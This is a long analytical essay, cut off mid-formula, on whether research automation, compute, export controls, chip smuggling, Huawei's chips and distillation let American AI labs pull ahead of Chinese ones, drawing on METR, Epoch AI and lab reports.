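If compute for experiments stays the same, tripling research output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates four to nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she thinks the true multiple today may be about ten.

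Under the same formula, automation could hurt Chinese labs. Suppose a lab has as many good researchers as its competitor but a tenth of the experiment compute. Its output is about a third of the competitor's (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). If agents do most of the work, labour depends on compute too, and a lab with a tenth of the compute for both agents and experiments has only a tenth of the output. Talented staff can then make up for less of the compute shortage. The formula is simple, and nobody has established that the two inputs matter equally, but this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact weights.

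### What the labs report about themselves

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in a second *Research acceleration* report. Between May and October, agent working time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per day, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). It reached eight workdays in the pre-training and post-training teams. Agents can run in parallel, so one person can use several workdays of agent time in a day.

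Research activity grew much less than agent time. In the four weeks to 18 October, each active experimenter at OpenAI ran 1.68 times as many experiments as in 2025, while agent time had risen more than elevenfold since May. A shortage of chips could explain the difference, but so could larger experiments or agents spending time on other work. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) had already pointed out that agent workdays measure running time rather than discoveries.

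The agents' abilities are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, they completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference software. The heaviest users' bills reached $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, that would be $5.75 million for one researcher, so a lab with little compute could not work this way on a large scale.

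By Anthropic's count, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude still worked under human supervision. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But agents probably take over the easiest tasks first, so the tasks Claude leads may account for much less than a quarter of the total difficulty.

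Staff estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence. Cotra reports that Anthropic employees estimate about a twelvefold benefit from internal models, close to her own figure of ten. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised an earlier claim of a fourfold gain because Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey behind it. In May, METR (2026) criticised another Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such questions badly.

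In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa, also of METR, starts from the amount of code Anthropic produces. He gives the simple case of a researcher who spends half the day coding and half on other work, and needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, this researcher could only double their research output, and therefore their code. A larger rise in code means that people have changed how they work, for example by testing many ideas in code that they would once have rejected on paper. This may be useful, but it doesn't speed up research in proportion to the code. Kwa estimates that the gain is plausibly more than twofold, but some of his colleagues disagree.

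DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai do not appear to publish comparable figures on their own use of agents. In his staircase to AGI, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, places AI that develops better AI after continual learning, which he regards as unsolved, so he apparently expects this step later than OpenAI does. Chinese labs may still use agents heavily, since they build capable coding agents and have good reason to use them, but outsiders can't tell how much faster their research has become.

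### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data on pre-training, reinforcement learning, compute and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities, measured on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

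Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic redacted it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make the case less convincing to everyone except METR. They also show that Anthropic believes competitors would benefit from knowing how Anthropic works, so secrecy presumably protects part of its lead.

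Under Anthropic's safety policy, progress is "dramatically accelerated" if it reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors it might be about to meet this threshold. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report, thinks it already has. The result surprised several specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

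In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that progress in public models alone could look like a single jump with the Mythos class, followed by growth at the old rate. According to Mowshowitz, adding the latest internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and makes the single-jump explanation much harder to defend. Comparing only the public models of American and Chinese labs could therefore miss the early stages of a growing lead.

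Some of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning rather than from AI researchers. Davidson points out that reinforcement learning let the same research effort bring larger gains. Chinese labs also use it, so this part of the speed-up should have helped them too.

### How well models do research

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff calculate it. They ask skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each takes. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the model's probability of success is

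p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve that CAISI uses, with human time as the measure of difficulty. When t equals h, the probability is 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The model itself usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. If β is 1, the odds of success are h/t. A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, so a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent would have a horizon of less than seven hours at 80 per cent.

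The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. They also added tasks that depend more on judgement, on which the models did worse. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

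Horizons in everyday work are much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by software, while real research depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with existing code. METR's human testers also lack the context an experienced employee would have, so they take longer. These differences explain why the benchmark estimates are longer, but they may not account for the size of the gap.

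Choosing good experiments is a separate skill. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests it with eight open-ended research tasks. One model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent carries them out, so a model cannot win just by coding better. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Models are compared with the best human attempt at each task, drawn from 24 recruited experts with at least two per task.

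Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), reaching the same score with about 43 per cent of the experimental compute. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the final scores from the same test show no acceleration. Scores tend to level off as a run goes on, so a slightly better model can pass the human score much earlier while finishing only slightly higher. *TasteVal* is good evidence that models can save compute on a problem someone has already chosen, but it doesn't measure whether they can choose an important one.

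Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents an acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Current agents therefore probably help most with the well-defined parts of research, and people still have to supply many of the ideas.

### What a constant lag means

If the time horizon grows exponentially, doubling every T months, the leader's horizon is 2^(L/T) times as long as that of a follower L months behind. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leader's horizon is about 3.2 times as long if the follower is six months behind, and about 1.8 times as long if it is three months behind.

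Starting from 27 hours, a follower that stays six months behind would develop as follows:

| Months from now | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 8.5 hours | 18.5 hours | 3.2 |
| 3.6 | 54 hours | 17 hours | 37 hours | 3.2 |
| 7.2 | 108 hours | 34 hours | 74 hours | 3.2 |

The difference in hours doubles each time, but the follower is no further behind in months, so a growing absolute gap doesn't prove that a lead compounds. The ratio grows only if the leader's current doubling time is shorter than the follower's. If the follower needed 4.5 months to double and the leader needed 3.6, the ratio would rise from 3.2 to 5 within a year, and the lag would grow from six months to 8.4.

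The ratio can grow even when the lag doesn't. Suppose research automation halves the leader's doubling time to 1.8 months, and the follower makes the same change six months later. After six months at the faster pace, the leader's horizon is about ten times the follower's, although the follower is still six months behind. Mowshowitz's remark about denser months describes this case. The lag grows only if the follower can't repeat the leader's acceleration.

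These ratios are only illustrative for China. METR measured DeepSeek and Qwen models and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, but had added no more Chinese models to its list by early May 2026. The doubling time may also be longer in practice, because Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. With a doubling time of 7.2 months, a six-month lag gives a ratio of only 1.8.

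### Why followers may keep up

Compute could limit the leader as well. If OpenAI's agents propose more experiments than its chips can run, improving the agents brings less and less benefit. Davidson thinks that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of this objection, because the acceleration has already happened, but that compute could still become a bottleneck later. Some methods may also show their value only in very large training runs, so experiments on small ones would miss them. In either case, the lead would depend more on who can buy the most chips than on AI speeding up its own development.

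Another reason for doubt is that current agents could help followers reproduce a discovery more than they help leaders make one. Agents are good at working towards clear targets, and a lab that knows a method works has a clear target. Anthropic's redactions would then matter a good deal, because a follower can copy only what it can observe or guess.

American companies also sell their agents. Anyone with access to Claude or GPT can use it to write training code, and Anthropic's complaints about unauthorised distillation imply that Chinese labs have had such access. Without it, they could still use their own models. If most research consists of jobs shorter than eight hours, a lab whose agents can handle an eight-hour task gets most of the benefit of a 27-hour agent. The longer horizon becomes more of an advantage as labs hand whole projects to agents. However, the best internal models are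 not for sale, and neither is the compute to run thousands of copies of them.

So far there is little evidence for the compounding argument. Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025, so a strong effect should have started to lengthen the Chinese lag during 2026. Instead, by Raschka's measure, Moonshot's lag fell by about a month between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. The gap widened only after that. Between 27 October and 8 December, the American lead on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 12 points to 18, according to Huxiu, which attributes part of the American momentum to research automation. But six weeks is a short period, it included several American releases, and Chinese labs were losing access to foreign chips and American models' outputs.

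Comparing the Chinese labs with American companies outside the top three is one way to separate these causes. Meta and xAI can buy advanced chips legally, but they don't have Anthropic's or OpenAI's internal models. If they fall behind as fast as the Chinese labs over the next year, research automation is a likely explanation. If only the Chinese labs fall behind, the restrictions on chips and distillation are more likely to be responsible.

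## Computing power, chips and export controls

At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone used nearly as much AI computing power as all the AI chips in China could supply. US export controls officially keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Chinese factories can't yet make enough to replace them. On simple assumptions, a lab with a tenth of its competitor's compute should be about two years behind, yet most measurements from 2026 put Chinese models only two to eight months behind. Rented and smuggled chips explain some of the difference. More of it is probably because it takes less compute to follow methods that another lab has already found.

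### What labs use compute for

In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving roughly a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). R&D took a larger share in 2024, mostly for experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI has found the same pattern at other labs.

A chip shortage probably does the least harm to the final training run. Pre-training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 10^25 operations. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, can do almost 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent of that speed, 50,000 H100s would finish in about six days. Real runs take longer because chips fail and engineers have to restart from an earlier point,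 but a lab with few chips can wait a few more weeks or train a smaller model.

Too little compute for experiments does more damage, and outsiders can't see it. A lab that has enough compute for only one large test a month has to guess which idea to test, and it may reject a good method after trying it on a model too small to show the benefit. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives this as one reason why China's many researchers can't fully make up for its lack of chips.

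A lab that runs short of compute for serving its models has to turn customers away, as Moonshot did after K3's launch, and loses income that could have paid for more chips. But serving is also the easiest job to hand to others, because a lab can publish a model's weights and let them run it. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

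In reinforcement learning, a model generates large amounts of text during training, as it does when serving customers. R1-Zero generated more than five million attempts for a program to grade. Generating text places much the same demands on a chip in both cases, so chips designed for serving are also useful for training reasoning models, which complicated the export controls.

### How much compute each side has

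Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents. As Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains, they divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiply by the number of chips. The unit ignores memory, software and the connections between chips. These are Epoch AI's estimates for the largest American labs in December 2025:

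| Lab | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of its computers, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its compute grew faster, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more with each watt. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how much of the parent company's hardware each lab gets.

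Epoch AI's comparison doesn't yet include Chinese labs. Huxiu cites an early December report by the Center for Technology & Statecraft, which estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026, five times as many as ByteDance's Seed team and more than 36 times as many as DeepSeek. A B300 is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, so DeepSeek would have at most 125,000 H100-equivalents, about what OpenAI had in early 2024. ByteDance would have about 900,000, which is more than xAI had at the end of 2025 and about seven times DeepSeek's total, so no single ratio describes the gap between American and Chinese labs.

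Estimates of the two countries' computing power agree more closely. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including Chinese-made chips. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, cites a White House estimate that the American share is 74 per cent. The writer Dan Wang puts the ratio of US to Chinese compute at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one.

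Epoch AI's shares are based on where chips are located, so China's share excludes the chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Cloud companies don't publish how many chips these are. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, so renting could add a third to its supply or multiply it more than fivefold. The upper figure is a ceiling, not a likely value, but even a quarter of it would double the compute available to Chinese companies.

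### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The first US controls applied to chipmaking equipment and to particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted all chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections to other chips, and DeepSeek used it to train V3 and R1. The department tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below them.

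The H20 does only about 15 per cent as many operations a second as the H100, but it can read its memory faster, which matters more when a model is writing text. The chip therefore became more useful as reasoning models spread. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticised the US government for taking months to act while such chips continued to flow to China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, objected to a $16 billion set of orders for 1.3 million H20s, which would have more than doubled China's stock of them.

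In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, so sales did not resume as Nvidia had hoped. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July.

The dispute then moved to the H200, an upgraded H100 that Nvidia released in March 2024. The chip is old by the industry's standards but still valuable. By the Institute for Progress's count, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of its generation. US policy now lets companies apply for licences to sell the H200 to China. According to the Institute for Progress, they must certify that the sales won't make American customers wait longer for chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise supply them. The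 rule provides no method for checking this. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* offers a starting point by converting numbers of chips into the memory, packaging and silicon wafers they require.

The number of licences matters a great deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that if China received three million H200s in 2026, they would provide more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so these chips alone would provide more computing power than China's entire stock at the end of 2025. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the controls as looser on paper but was unsure how many more chips Nvidia would legally ship.

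Washington relaxed the rules on some chip sales but tightened those on renting chips. Chinese companies that passed certain checks could generally rent advanced chips abroad until a rule of 19 November 2026 required a licence. If companies like Moonshot do much of their training overseas, this rule affects them more than another limit on chip sales would.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total AI compute. The 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled in.

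Epoch AI calculated the figure in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Its central guess was that investigators find about a quarter of the smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It then estimated the number of sellers inside China and multiplied it by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend on largely the same journalism, and some chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

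Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. In the largest single case, which is also consistent with traffic on this scale, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company that sent servers on to China.

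Smuggled chips have disadvantages that the totals don't show. Buyers often pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and one seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Orders of this size are useful for experiments or for serving a model, but a cluster for a large training run would require hundreds of such orders.

### Huawei and the limits of domestic supply

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that the newest model, the Ascend 950, does about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which puts Huawei roughly four years behind. Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Because Huawei's chips are also much weaker, its output will equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

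David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an even lower estimate from the Institute for Progress of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei in 2026, about 1 to 2 per cent of American production. Analysts agree that Huawei's output is small, although their estimates differ several-fold.

Manufacturing is one limit. US controls restrict sales of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, therefore fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as its Taiwanese competitor TSMC. Huawei could compensate with larger pieces of silicon, called dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random with density D, the share of working dies of area A is

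e^(−AD).

Huawei probably made the dies in the Ascend 950 smaller so that a larger share of them would work, although this reduced the computing power per chip. If 40 per cent of dies worked at roughly 665 square millimetres, the size in Huawei's 2025 chip, about 58 per cent would work at the Ascend 950's 400 square millimetres.

Memory is the tighter limit for now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked in layers beside the processor, to deliver data fast enough. Huawei relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Half of this year's Ascend chips appear to use slower memory instead. By 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply, and it will get about nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia a 99-fold advantage, so Huawei's output would be about 1 per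 cent of Nvidia's if it used only Chinese HBM. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times the domestic supply, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Huawei's chips look more competitive at generating text than at training models. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the version of the Ascend 950 with the faster memory and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as many operations per dollar, but the two chips move the same amount of data per dollar. Generating text depends heavily on moving data, so Huawei can compete on the cost of serving users while remaining weak at training. Epoch AI noted that in 2025 ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for serving and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

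Huawei also compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them into a single system, 384 against Nvidia's 72. This requires more chips, which Huawei can't produce fast enough. One of its executives said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs. That claim has some merit for the design of large systems, but not for the quantity of chips.

### LongCat-2.0

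Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the best-known evidence that a company can train a large model without Nvidia hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and asks whether this is technically plausible.

If the accelerators were about as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, 50,000 of them could complete a training run the size of V4-Pro's in ten days at 30 per cent of their peak speed, or in a month at 10 per cent. Keeping that many chips working together would be harder. In mid-2025 Epoch AI described Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented, and noted that Huawei's own published training runs had used only several thousand chips. Meituan would have had to use about ten times as many within a year.

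The speech recognition company iFlytek had reportedly trained a language model entirely on Chinese hardware by January 2024. But more than 90 per cent of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in Epoch AI's data used Western chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models for users but only beginning to be used for training.

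"Chinese chips" can also contain foreign parts. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, they found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. So even if Meituan's account is accurate, it doesn't show that China could train such models without foreign components.

### Electricity

China builds power stations much faster than the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes this speed as a way for China to narrow the gap in AI. Its examples include a floating wind platform, 70 kilometres off the southern coast, that is as tall as a 73-storey building.

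Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia provides 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's fleet used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, so a Chinese operator with domestic chips needs roughly twice as much electricity for the same nominal computing power.

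Cheap electricity, however, does little to reduce the total cost. The Horinger site cost $6.4 billion, or $79,000 for each H100-equivalent. Spread over five years, that is nearly $16,000 a year. The 2.1 kilowatts of continuous power for each H100-equivalent would cost about $1,500 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so halving the price of electricity would save less than 5 per cent of the total.

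AI companies need to get power quickly. OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2025, and chips can't be used until a data centre has the power to run them. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have only a short time in which to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. If the American grid can't keep up, the US won't be able to use its full advantage in chips. But China can't fully benefit from its power stations while it lacks chips. In 2024 American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity and Chinese ones about 140, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*. That gap is far smaller than the gap in AI compute, presumably because most data centres then did ordinary computing. Electricity would give China a much greater advantage if Washington let it import millions of H200 chips.

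### Designs that save compute

Mixture of experts saves arithmetic by leaving most of the network idle. At each layer, a small component called a router scores a set of subnetworks, the experts, for the current token. The few with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x),

where x is the input, Eᵢ(x) is an expert's output, gᵢ is its weight and the sum covers only the chosen experts. A version of Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro that used all 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, instead of 104 billion, would need about 27 times as much arithmetic. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used every parameter would probably also be better. Training has to keep the router from sending most tokens to a few favourites, or the chips that hold the other experts will have nothing to do.

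A mixture-of-experts model keeps all its experts in memory, including the idle ones, so K3 needs 1.4 terabytes for its weights even at 4 bits per parameter. The Decoder reports that they don't fit on one of Nvidia's standard eight-chip B200 servers. The design needs less arithmetic but more memory, and Chinese chip companies lack fast memory. It therefore suits a lab that rents or smuggles Nvidia chips better than one that depends on Huawei.

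Attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to all earlier ones, takes a lot of computation in long texts, as it does in long videos, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tokens. A million tokens make about 500 billion pairs, and the model repeats the comparisons in many layers. Sparse attention first uses a quicker calculation to pick out the earlier tokens most likely to matter. If each token then attends to only 2,000 of them, the number of full comparisons falls 250-fold, to 2 billion. The selection still takes some computation, and the model may miss a relevant passage.

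Compressed attention saves memory. A model stores numbers called keys and values for each token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. If a model with 60 layers stores 32,768 of these numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes each, a million tokens take up 3.9 terabytes. If the model learns to pack the same information into 576 numbers per token in each layer, the million tokens take up 69 gigabytes, which fits on a single H100. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, said that Chinese labs had found methods that reduce the complexity of attention by a factor of about ten. He attributed this to their shortage of compute.

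Low-precision arithmetic stores and multiplies numbers with fewer digits. A common 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Software gives each small block of numbers a shared scale to cover a useful range. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.0273 becomes 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, an error of about 10 per cent. Across thousands of weights, many errors cancel out. The 4-bit version of a model needs a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, and the chip can do several times as many operations a second. Training is more sensitive to low precision than running a finished model, because rounding can erase small adjustments to the weights. Developers therefore usually keep a more precise copy of the weights to adjust.

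None of these designs is unique to China. Chan notes, for example, that American labs and chip companies work together on 4-bit formats, but he thinks efficiency is more central to Chinese research, mostly out of necessity. Because Chinese labs publish so much of this work, American labs can apply the same efficiency gains to a much larger supply of chips.

### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap implies

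Suppose better methods reduce the compute needed to reach any given capability by a factor of g each year. A lab with 1/r of the leader's compute must then wait until the methods have improved r-fold. The wait is t years, where gᵗ = r, so

t = ln r / ln g.

If the leader has 10 times as much compute (r = 10) and compute triples each year (g = 3), the formula predicts a lag of about 25 months. For DeepSeek, with r at 36, it predicts 39 months. The measured lag is far shorter. At g = 3, a six-month lag would mean the leader had only 1.7 times as much effective compute.

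One reason is that the formula holds the follower's compute constant. The amount of new AI compute sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If each lab's compute grows at that rate and methods improve threefold a year, the follower's combined gain is 7.5-fold a year, and the lag falls from 25 months to about 14.

Comparing total compute also overstates the gap in training runs. An American lab with ten units of compute might use five to serve users, four for experiments and one for its final training run. A Chinese lab with one unit could put half of it into its final run, which would then be only a factor of two smaller. At the same growth rates, its lag would be about four months, within the measured range. These shares are invented, but they fit what is known about OpenAI's spending.

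The Chinese lab in this example has very little left for experiments, so it has to learn from others which methods work, and it largely can. The AI Futures Project describes algorithmic secrets as "leaky", with every lab taking ideas from the others. Researchers also publish papers and change employers. Distillation may be another shortcut. This explanation supports thezvi's description of Chinese labs as fast followers, since it accounts for a short lag without implying that they could take the lead.

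Extra compute also brings diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, but that its research is only about 1.9 times as fast because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Efficiency gains at Chinese labs, along with rented and smuggled chips, reduce the effective difference further. Public benchmarks may also make the lag look shorter than it is. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say how much each contributes, but the gap between 25 months and the measured lag doesn't prove that compute is unimportant.

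### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls can point to the US lead in computing power. The Institute for Progress projected in October 2025 that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Anthropic argues that America's main task is to avoid squandering its advantage. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker competitors, but Liang had no such reason to exaggerate the effect of the bans.

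China has continued to produce strong models, as opponents of the controls point out. A competitive model is weak evidence against the controls, however, because one good training run takes a small part of a country's compute. RAND made this point in 2025, arguing that controls affect a whole industry more than any single run. The effects of the controls should appear in overloaded servers, cancelled experiments and slower releases. K3's launch and the reported delays of November 2026 fit this prediction.

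Smuggling and the use of foreign data centres are stronger evidence that the controls have failed. If a third of China's compute is smuggled and its companies rent an equal amount abroad, the controls have stopped far less than Washington intended. TSMC also made an estimated two million or more dies for Huawei's front companies after the restrictions began. But these are failures of enforcement, and supporters of the controls see them as a reason for stricter rules. The success of stricter rules would depend on how well officials can track chips already in dozens of countries.

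Another claim is that the controls made Chinese labs stronger by forcing them to be efficient. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence of this in data on software and research. Around major US policy events, Chinese developers made more copies of language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to work on themselves. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for China and 0.012 for the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards compression and other ways of saving compute.

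The shift in research is good evidence that scarcity changed what Chinese scientists worked on. The increase on GitHub is small, about one extra copy per project every eight weeks, and interest in language models was growing quickly anyway. Jin and colleagues claim only an association. Neither result shows that Chinese labs would be weaker if they had more chips. A lab with both good methods and plenty of compute could run more experiments. Chinese buyers pay up to twice the normal price for smuggled chips, which suggests that they would rather have the compute.

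The argument is stronger for chipmakers than for AI labs. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's AI chip market. By May 2025 its share was 50 per cent, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants to sell there. Lost sales give Huawei customers and a reason to improve its software. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to resume, China restricted it, which suggests that Beijing accepts some shortage now to build its own industry. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to be three to four years behind Nvidia's in 2030, so the controls are likely to hold back Chinese AI for the rest of the decade, though they may also leave Nvidia with a stronger competitor after that.

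## Training on the outputs of American models

Several Chinese companies have probably trained their models extensively on the answers of American ones. Anthropic attributes about 190 million exchanges with Claude between March and July 2026 to five of them. Such training can shorten the lag behind American models, especially in coding and agent work, but it can't supply a strong base model or the systems for large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic tightened its defences from the end of August, and reports of delays at Chinese labs followed in November. By then Washington had also restricted rented chips, which may also explain the delays.

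### What a student model learns from its teacher

Distillation takes its name from a method that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published in 2015, which trains a student model on a teacher model's internal probabilities for every possible next token. Customers of closed models usually see only the text. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most distillation today therefore trains the student on that text instead.

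Suppose the teacher gives token x a probability of p(x) and the student gives it q(x). With access to the probabilities, training reduces

−Σ p(x) ln q(x),

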